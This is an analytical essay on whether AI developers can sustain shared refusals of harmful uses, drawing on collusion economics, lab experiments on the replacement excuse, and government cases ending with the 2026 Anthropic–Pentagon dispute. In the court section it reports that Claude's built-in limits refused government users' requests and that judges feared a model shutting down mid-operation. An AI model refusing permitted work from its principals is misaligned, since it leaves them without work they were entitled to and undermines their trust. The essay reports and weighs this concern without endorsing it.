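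### When suppliers can go on refusing together

Dewatripont and Tirole find that when prices are fixed and customers want low standards, each supplier has more reason to be strict if its rivals are strict. Taking a customer from a careful rival does more harm than taking one from a careless rival, so it is less attractive to a supplier that cares about harm. The same market may therefore settle at either a high standard or a low one, so it matters whether a high standard would last once suppliers had reached it.

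Suppose Alder and Birch are the only suppliers and both refuse the debt collectors. While they do, each earns b a year from the public's trust and from regulators leaving the industry alone. If one of them accepts while the other refuses, it earns V that year. The other then accepts as well, and from the next year each earns v. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar received next year. Refusing for ever is worth

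b + δb + δ²b + … = b / (1 − δ)

Accepting now is worth

V + δv / (1 − δ)

Refusing is at least as profitable if

δ ≥ (V − b) / (V − v)

With b = $10 million, V = $50 million and v = $4 million, δ must be at least 40/46, or about 0.87, which means each company must discount future money at an annual rate of no more than about 15%. If b is no larger than v, no amount of patience is enough, because the suppliers lose nothing when the standard collapses.

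Economists use the same calculation to study price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers n identical firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins the whole market once, and a price war then wipes out everyone's profits. Here V is n times b and v is zero, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and three need at least 0.67. Competition authorities worry about markets with few firms, high barriers to entry and prices that everyone can see. The same conditions would make a shared refusal easier to maintain.

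Modest changes to the example can undo the refusal.

| Change to the example | Discount factor needed | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 15% |
| Others react after six months | 0.76 | 32% |
| Others react after three years | 0.95 | 5% |
| Four suppliers share the benefits | 0.94 | 7% |
| Ten suppliers share the benefits | 0.98 | 3% |
| Accepting alone earns $200 million | 0.97 | 3% |
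| A newcomer may end the standard, with a 10% chance each year | 0.97 | 4% |

Slow detection matters because a supplier that secretly accepts keeps collecting $50 million a year until the others notice and react. If that takes k years, the discount factor has to be at least 0.87^(1/k). The others might learn of a public contract within days, but a private one that allows a forbidden use could stay hidden for years, especially if nobody has defined the use precisely.

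Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a related problem in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the arrangement they examine, the leading firm pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, until either the research or its rival catches up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find this restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. They study speed rather than refusal, but in both cases a firm has less reason to hold back if its rival could be secretly cheating.

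Having more suppliers matters because each gets a smaller share of the standard's benefits, while one that breaks the standard still wins all the refused business. The rows for four and ten suppliers assume that b and v shrink in proportion and V stays the same.

A newcomer with no reputation to protect and no business that depends on public trust has a b of zero. It would need a discount factor of 50/46 to refuse, which is above 1, so it accepts however patient it is. The possibility that a newcomer will arrive also weakens existing suppliers' commitment to the standard. As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, firms have less to lose from retaliation if entry will destroy their profits anyway. In the example, once the yearly chance that a newcomer will end the standard exceeds 13%, even perfectly patient suppliers prefer to accept now.

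Whether the newcomer ends the standard depends on what b consists of. Alder might keep the trust of its own customers and employees after Cedar starts serving debt collectors, but it would probably lose the benefit of light regulation, which depends on the whole industry. If outsiders judge only the industry's average conduct, as in Baland and Ferroni's model, almost all of b is shared and one newcomer can spoil it for everyone.

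### What happens to a supplier that breaks the standard

The calculation assumes that Alder will accept if Birch does, but a supplier that refuses on principle might not. If Alder keeps refusing, Birch can earn $50 million every year and has no financial reason to stop. A firm known to be principled is therefore less likely to break a shared standard, but also less able to deter others from breaking it.

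Ivaldi and colleagues argue that retaliation must hurt the offender enough to deter it, and that the other firms must find it in their interest to retaliate. Retaliation doesn't have to copy the offence. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival. AI suppliers might end joint research with an offender or publicise its conduct, neither of which would require them to harm any debtors. Publicity works only if someone the offender depends on, such as its employees or other customers, objects to the conduct.

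Even when the numbers favour refusing, Alder may accept if it expects Birch to accept. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory can identify the arrangements a group of firms could sustain, but cannot predict which one they will reach.

### Trust and the five factors

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate, which it defines as developing responsibly on the understanding that others will too. The paper is mainly about companies that might cut safety work to develop faster, but it also counts the revenue lost by declining to build a harmful system as a cost of responsible development.

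Let p be the probability that Alder gives to Birch refusing. Alder should refuse if its average payoff from refusing, weighted by that probability, is higher than its average payoff from accepting. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a supplier that refuses alone earns $2 million that year, before giving up and accepting. Counting future years at their discounted value, Alder gets $100 million if both refuse and $38 million if only Alder does. Accepting gets it $86 million if Birch refuses and $40 million if Birch accepts. Refusing is better if

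100p + 38(1 − p) > 86p + 40(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 12.5%, so Alder needs only a little confidence in Birch. If there were no later years, accepting would be better for Alder no matter what Birch did. Askell and colleagues likewise expect repeated dealings to make cooperation easier, because companies can build trust and respond to each other.

One of their five factors, High Trust, is confidence that others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs, and weakening any of them raises the confidence Alder needs in Birch. Shared Upside is a large gain when everyone cooperates. If mutual refusal earned each company $9 million a year instead of $10 million, Alder would need 33% confidence. Low Exposure means a company loses little by cooperating alone. If a year of refusing alone lost Alder $10 million, it would need 50%. Low Advantage means a company gains little by exploiting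 the others' restraint. If accepting alone earned $60 million, Alder would need 33%. Shared Downside is a bad result for everyone when nobody cooperates. If that result improved from $4 million a year to $5 million, Alder would need 38%.

Small changes in profit can therefore require much more trust. Askell and colleagues add that both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves, and that cooperation is harder when the leaders are closely matched because each has more to gain by getting ahead. They note that their model doesn't account for companies cooperating to different degrees, falling short unintentionally, or disagreeing about whether someone has broken an agreement.

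Researchers disagree most about whether a shared danger restrains competitors. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous one may not. In his model of a race to build human-level AI, a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally, whichever of them causes it. A competitor that expects the other to go ahead faces the danger either way, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk rules out endless racing.

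The models differ on whether one competitor's restraint can affect what the other does. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider companies that have not started racing. Tan's conclusion, like the replacement argument, takes the other side's choice as fixed. It is strongest where the winner takes nearly everything and the competition happens only once. Suppliers deciding whether to serve debt collectors will face the same choice every year, so the threat of losing public trust can influence them if each believes its own refusal helps preserve that trust.

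### Conditions for a stable coordinated standard

Together, these models suggest that a coordinated standard is most likely to last when:

1. Every member earns more when all refuse than when all accept.
2. No single contract is worth so much that a member would give up the later benefits to get it.
3. The members agree on what counts as a breach and find out about one quickly.
4. A breach costs the offender something, through a response the other members are willing to carry out.
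5. Few suppliers are able to serve the refused use, and all of them have joined.
6. New suppliers appear slowly, or have their own reasons to join.
7. A member that finds itself refusing alone can stay in business until others respond.
8. Members expect each other to keep refusing, and care enough about future years for that to matter.

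## Laboratory experiments on the argument that someone else will do it

In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe how people weigh profit against harm, which economists have to assume when they model competition. The researchers offer participants money to cause a real harm, and vary whether somebody else could cause it if the participant refuses.

### Mice, money and repetition

The best-known of these experiments is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's "Morals and Markets" (*Science*, 2013). They offered some participants €10 to have a healthy young mouse gassed. Others acted as buyers and sellers, and a mouse died whenever a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20. The mice were left over from animal research and laboratories would normally have gassed them all, so each refusal saved a mouse. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9%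 of people accepted the €10 when they decided alone, compared with 75.9% in markets where each person could trade at most once.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, doubted this because the people deciding alone had chosen once, while those in the market had bargained ten times. They ran their own experiment in Zurich, where the harm was losing a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In the market version, two people had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. In the other version, one person decided which splits to accept and a passive partner had no say. Some participants did this once and others ten times. Of the 666 participants, 200 were passive partners and 62 only judged how acceptable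 it was to take the money. All but one of those 62 expected most people to call taking it inappropriate.

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's main result, but found that repetition rather than the market explained it. Repetition may have mattered partly because both teams measured willingness by the lowest price a person accepted in any round. Someone who gave in once in ten rounds therefore counted as willing, and ten rounds offer more chances to give in than one.

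Ziegler and colleagues later kept the number of rounds equal and found that both repetition and the market mattered. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone gave up a charity donation at least once for an equal or smaller amount of cash, compared with 89% of people in a market. In the first round, the figures were 49% and 62%, a difference that is only weak evidence of a market effect by itself.

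None of these comparisons tests the replacement argument. When two people bargain over a mouse, either of them can save it by refusing.

### When one acceptance is enough

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested how people choose when refusing may not prevent the harm. In the experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight. Anyone in a group who accepted got €10, whatever the others did, but a single acceptance killed all eight of the group's mice.

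Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% accepted. In groups of eight, 58.6% did, so deciding in a group changed the answer of about one person in eight. Every group lost its mice, mostly because one acceptance was enough for that to happen. Even if people in groups had accepted only as often as those deciding alone, all eight members would have refused just 0.7% of the time (0.54^8), and nearly every group would still have lost its mice.

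Falk and colleagues explain the change with a simple calculation. Let v be what saving the eight mice is worth to a participant, in euros, and q the probability that the other seven all refuse. Somebody who cares only about consequences should take the money if

10 > q × v

If q is 25%, this person should refuse only if saving the mice is worth more than €40 to them. People who accept for this reason make a group less likely to refuse, which gives the next person a stronger reason to accept.

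A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled everyone's donation, 58.3% took it, and again no group saved its donation. Falk and colleagues then ran a second round that the participants had not expected. The share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members now knew that somebody had taken it in the first round, and hardly changed among people deciding alone.

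In both experiments, people who thought it unlikely that everyone else would refuse were more likely to accept. They might have chosen first and then given a low estimate as an excuse. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 observers with no stake in the donations to make the same estimate, and their average was about the same as the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance. Given how often people accepted, the chance that seven randomly chosen members would all refuse was about 0.2%. If participants had known this, more of them would presumably have taken the money.

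In the version closest to AI supply, group members decided one after another, knowing what earlier members had done. A refused customer similarly tends to approach developers one at a time, and later developers may know what earlier ones decided. About 32% of people took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95% once somebody had. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation. Among people who went first, 43% accepted in the first round and 77% in the second, by which time most had seen a donation lost.

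In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of participants who put their chance of making a difference at zero still turned down the money. They behaved like the suppliers in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory who care about the act more than its scale.

In all of these groups, one person earning €10 did not reduce what anyone else could earn. A developer that accepts a refused contract takes business that another developer could have had, and an experiment needs a market to test the effect of that competition.

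### A market where anyone can be replaced

Ziegler and colleagues ran a laboratory market in Amsterdam. Five buyers and five sellers traded through computers, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The first buyer and seller to agree had €3.80 to share, and later pairs had €2.40, €0.60, €0.40 and finally €0.20, or about €0.10 each.

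The three main versions, with 100 participants each, differed in how much each person could trade. In SINGLE, each person could trade one unit, so five trades were possible. In MULTI, each person could trade three units, so fifteen trades were possible, three at each level of profit. FULL also had fifteen possible trades but no personal limit, so any one buyer or seller could take part in all of them.

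| | SINGLE | MULTI | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most units one person can trade | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Trades possible if everyone takes part | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Trades possible if one seller refuses | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Share of possible trades that took place | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Participants who attempted the €0.20 trades | 16% | 32% | 83% |

In SINGLE and MULTI, a seller who refuses to trade makes a fifth of the market's potential trade impossible, because the other sellers can't exceed their own limits. In FULL, the other sellers can replace all of the refuser's trade, so the replacement rate can reach 1 and no participant is pivotal. The limits in MULTI resemble a chip shortage in which every developer's capacity is already committed.

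Part of the gap between 16% and 83% comes from the trading rules. By the fifth trade in SINGLE, only one buyer and one seller still have a unit left, so most participants cannot attempt it even if they are willing to, whereas all ten can in FULL. Comparing market behavior with the same people's private choices avoids this problem. When Ziegler and colleagues offered the participants in FULL €0.20 each to cancel a donation outside the market, only 9% accepted, but 83% tried to get a share of €0.20 in the market.

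### Replacement or market selection

FULL could have reached 99% in two ways. Participants might have reasoned that somebody else would make the trade if they didn't. Or there might have been market selection, with a few people who didn't care about the donations doing all the late trading while everyone else didn't trade.

The trading records suggest that selection played a small part. Before the market opened, Ziegler and colleagues measured how much money each person wanted for cancelling a donation. In FULL, 94% of the people who wanted less than the median attempted the least profitable trades, but so did 72% of those who wanted more.

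Ziegler and colleagues ran a further experiment to test directly whether the late trades depended on a few indifferent people. Using the same measurements, they filled some markets with people from the middle half of the range, and told them so, and filled others with people from the two extremes. If the late trades had depended on a few indifferent people, the middle groups should have stopped earlier. They completed 99.8% of possible trades, and the groups from the extremes completed 100%.

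So selection wasn't needed to produce the result. But trade was already at 99%, which means selection could hardly have increased it. Unlike Birch, the traders also could not grow by reinvesting their profits.

To test the replacement argument, Ziegler and colleagues changed participants' beliefs about how many others would try to trade. Everyone in this experiment traded under the rules of FULL. Just before the thirteenth trade, some participants learned that an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point in an earlier session, while others learned of a session in which nobody had been. The second message reduced the number of others they expected to try to trade by 3.7, and it made those who moved first 26 percentage points less likely to try themselves. The effect faded later in the experiment, as participants saw that their own market was busy.

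This is the best evidence that the argument changes behaviour, because the experimenters chose who heard which news. But it does not quite test whether people felt replaceable. Somebody who hears that eight others traded may conclude that trading is acceptable, or may not want to be the only one who loses out. Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants in other sessions how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. The answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade, and did not predict their own trading in the same way. The question may have been too hard to answer while the market was running.

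### Weaker norms and weaker compliance

When people behave worse in a market, the norm against the behaviour (the shared view that people ought not to do it) may have weakened, or they may still hold that view but comply with it less. Suppose Birch's managers start selling calls that press distressed debtors. If they now see this as ordinary business, they would oppose a law against it. If they dislike it but think Cedar would sell the calls anyway, they might welcome a law that binds Cedar too.

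Ziegler and colleagues measured the norm against trading separately from people's compliance with it. After the trading, they asked participants how socially appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1, and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer in the session, which rewards people for reporting the shared view rather than their own. In every version of the market, the average answer was that trading was at least somewhat inappropriate. People judged it slightly less harshly in a market than in a private choice, so markets did weaken the norm a little. But the ratings in FULL and MULTI were statistically indistinguishable, although people in FULL traded far more, so the two markets differed in compliance with the norm and not in the norm itself.

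With a hundred people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference in norms. The question also concerned a payment of €1, whereas the last trades in FULL paid about ten cents. Trading does seem to have affected participants, however. After trading in MULTI or FULL, they wanted about 20 cents less to cancel a donation than before. They also thought other people were more selfish than those people's private choices had shown. AI developers could make the same mistake if they judge their rivals' principles by the contracts those rivals sign.

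Ziegler and colleagues infer that removing the worst actors from a market may achieve little if others can replace them. They doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will solve America's opioid crisis. They would rather limit how much each supplier can sell, so that each refusal makes a difference again. They expect some public support for such limits because the traders themselves disapproved of the outcome.

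A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that support. In *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), people made purchases that caused carbon emissions, either as the only buyer or in a market shared with a second buyer who could buy what the first declined. They then voted on a carbon price. Sharing the market lowered support for the carbon price by five percentage points when the revenue would go to the general state budget, and made no difference under two other uses of the revenue. It also raised total emissions, apparently because second buyers bought what the first declined, rather than because people expected them to.

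### Whether a clear norm can hold

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reached a more hopeful result. They concluded that data from their experiments on what they call the replacement excuse are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits its effect. An earlier version of the paper (2017) made the stronger claim that people used the excuse where no norm existed, but not where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral.

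The 2017 wording is hard to reconcile with FULL. Across all their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that 841 of 1,022 participants rated taking €1 in place of the donation as inappropriate, so a norm existed, but most people in FULL ignored it. The 2023 wording is compatible with FULL, since a norm that can limit the excuse may not do so in every case.

The norm may have held in one study but not the other because of differences in its strength or in the setting. People may abandon a norm when €1.50 worth of vaccine is at stake but keep one against a more serious harm. Severity can't fully explain the difference, though, because Falk and colleagues found some effect even when the harm was killing mice. The settings also differed. Ziegler and colleagues group Bartling and Özdemir's experiments with those on choices outside markets, whereas people in FULL watched others trade repeatedly,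 and each trade showed that refusing would have achieved nothing. People might follow a norm when making a single private decision but abandon it once they see others break it, as happened when Falk and colleagues had people decide in turn. An experiment could test these explanations by separately varying the strength of the norm and the visibility of other people's choices.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, investigated this discrepancy with a survey of 2,369 people in Germany. Participants made three choices between a cheaper product and one that caused lower emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing extra. The effect on a choice between T-shirts was similar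 but less certain, and there was no clear effect on a choice between apples.

For one participant in five, Danzer and Holzmann carried out one of the choices, either by paying out the money saved or by funding an equivalent cut in emissions. Nobody else could undo that cut, so choosing the train had its full effect, and the excuse that others might fly did not apply to the real stakes. A reminder that others might fly still influenced some participants.

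Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, Danzer and Holzmann found that the excuse also shifted some norms. People who read it rated the ordinary T-shirt and the apples from New Zealand as more acceptable, though not the flight. Norms about shopping may be easier to shift than norms about taking vaccines from children. On this evidence, the two main studies are compatible if norms work better in some situations than in others. A norm against exploiting distressed people might restrain Alder and Birch for years, then fail quickly once Cedar openly makes the calls.

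### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond when a rival lowers its standard. Participants played in pairs as rival AI developers. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also added to the risk of a setback for players who won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

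The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development about as often at 90% as at 60%.

The highlighted results come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after the planned tests and are more likely to find one by chance. The main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the odds were roughly 80% higher for players who were level with their rival, and the effect appeared in every version of the analysis.

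The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. When both players had last chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players whose own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

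Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Players also bore their own risks, whereas in the running example the debtors bear the harm of a contract that Alder and Birch are competing for. The experiment does support one step in the race to the bottom, where one developer lowers its standard because it has seen another do so.

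### From participants to companies

Most of the evidence on the replacement argument comes from students in Bonn, Zurich, Amsterdam and Tilburg. Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' sessions earned about €20 on average. Danzer and Holzmann surveyed a cross-section of German adults, but studied them as shoppers.

Experiments with these participants can show whether changing one condition changes behaviour. MULTI and FULL differed only in the personal limit, so the limit must have caused the difference in trading. Managers can also reason that someone else would do it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, on what would have happened if he had refused: "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Fastow made the argument but did not accept it as an excuse, much as participants in FULL condemned the trades they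 were making.

The effects may differ in size among AI developers. Participants in FULL were anonymous and had 14 seconds for each decision. An AI developer can take months, write a policy in advance and ask its rivals what they intend to do. Its employees may resign over a contract, and its customers may read about it. These differences should make refusal easier than it was in the laboratory. However, a developer that refuses may give up millions of dollars that its investors expect it to earn, while a student who refused a late trade gave up about ten cents.

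Traders in FULL were also perfect substitutes for one another, which AI models rarely are. A developer's managers have to estimate how much of a use others would supply if the developer refused, and they may be wrong. Falk and colleagues' participants overestimated how much their own refusal would matter, but a manager whose bonus depends on the contract may well underestimate it.

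## Government customers that one AI developer refused and others served

AI developers' most public refusals have been to governments. Governments announce their suppliers, and companies can sue them, so outsiders can more easily see who replaced a developer that refused a government than one that refused a private customer like the debt collector.

### Project Maven and police facial recognition

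In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google became one of its suppliers. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

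The Pentagon had nine months to replace Google on Maven. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a young weapons company, was working on the project, and in December Business Insider reported that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over from Google. By 2025 Palantir's Maven contract had a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion. Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. That December its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

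In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition within four days. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon told police to stop using its system, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology.

Substitute suppliers had little business to take over. Microsoft said it had no American police forces as customers, and specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already served many of them. The specialists kept selling, and by 2021 Clearview claimed more than 3,100 American agencies as users. A police force that lost Rekognition could switch to one of them at once. The three large companies that acted in the same week had no agreement with each other, though their actions may have looked like a coordinated standard.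 The suppliers that mattered most to the police had not joined them.

Their policies have since diverged. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but the Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. In 2024, Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM agreed in 2023 to work on a biometrics system for the British Home Office that includes facial matching. It said this was different from the general-purpose product it had given up. Five years after the three announcements, Congress had not passed the law Microsoft was waiting for.

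### The 2026 dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the court record in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and strikes targets by itself. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted those terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

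That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

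In the last week of February, Elon Musk's xAI accepted that standard for classified systems, where Claude had been the only frontier model. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the two limits. After that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it on security grounds, or perhaps compel it to serve without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies.

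Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. (Anthropic loosened its general safety policy the same week, in a separate decision.) The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

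Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. The federal appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force on 8 April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's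 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with several other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A week later a senior Pentagon official confirmed that the blacklist still stood, despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

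### Whether the law or the supplier should set limits

The Pentagon argues that the law, rather than the seller, should determine how the military uses a product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

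On that account, the two sides were arguing about who would judge borderline cases. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. A commander cannot easily plan operations that rely on a tool if its maker may dispute what the contract allows.

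Anthropic limited Claude's use in lethal weapons because it thought Claude could not yet control them reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seems to.

The Pentagon has a good reply on weapons, since it tests each model before using it and could find out whether Claude was reliable. Its case on surveillance is weaker, because voters will rarely see a classified surveillance programme and so will rarely be able to correct it. Microsoft's Smith also wanted elected governments to make the rules for facial recognition, but he was asking for new laws, while the Pentagon was relying on existing ones.

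The word "veto" also overstates a supplier's power. A supplier can veto a use only if the customer cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon could. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws differ in wording. Section 3252, the law before Lin, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, the law before the appeals court, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. A company that openly limits its own product fits the second definition more easily than the first, so in principle both courts could have read their statutes correctly, though they also disagreed about what had happened.

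Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could not change the model, shut it down or see what users typed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk of a tampered update. Hegseth announced the designation one business day before the memo justifying it was ready. The law required the Pentagon to explain which milder measures it had considered, but the record contained no such explanation. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

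The appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, was more concerned with limits that Anthropic builds into the model before delivery. Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that these limits had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The dispute about the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

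Lin had discussed one such stoppage, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and thought it unimportant. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin's account is more persuasive on whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage the Pentagon. It doesn't fully answer Katsas's concern, because a model can refuse a task at a bad moment even if its maker means no harm. That could happen with other developers' models too, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than those models.

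The sharpest disagreement was about the government's motive. The American constitution forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract and kept negotiating, and had acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin noted that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

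The dates cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The memo supports Lin more directly, but it also lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a reason. Lin also noted that the government had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

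The majority's reasoning matters more to other developers than its view of Anthropic. Under that reasoning, a company has the right to argue for limits on AI, but the government can exclude it for insisting on those limits in a contract. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

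Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide the free speech question (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to*, 2026). Of the four judges who have ruled on the designations, two have found for each side.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed pro-government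 rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What OpenAI supplied that Anthropic had refused

OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, OpenAI obtained much the same limits that led to Anthropic losing its place as a Pentagon supplier. The passages of the agreement that OpenAI published only partly support its claim.

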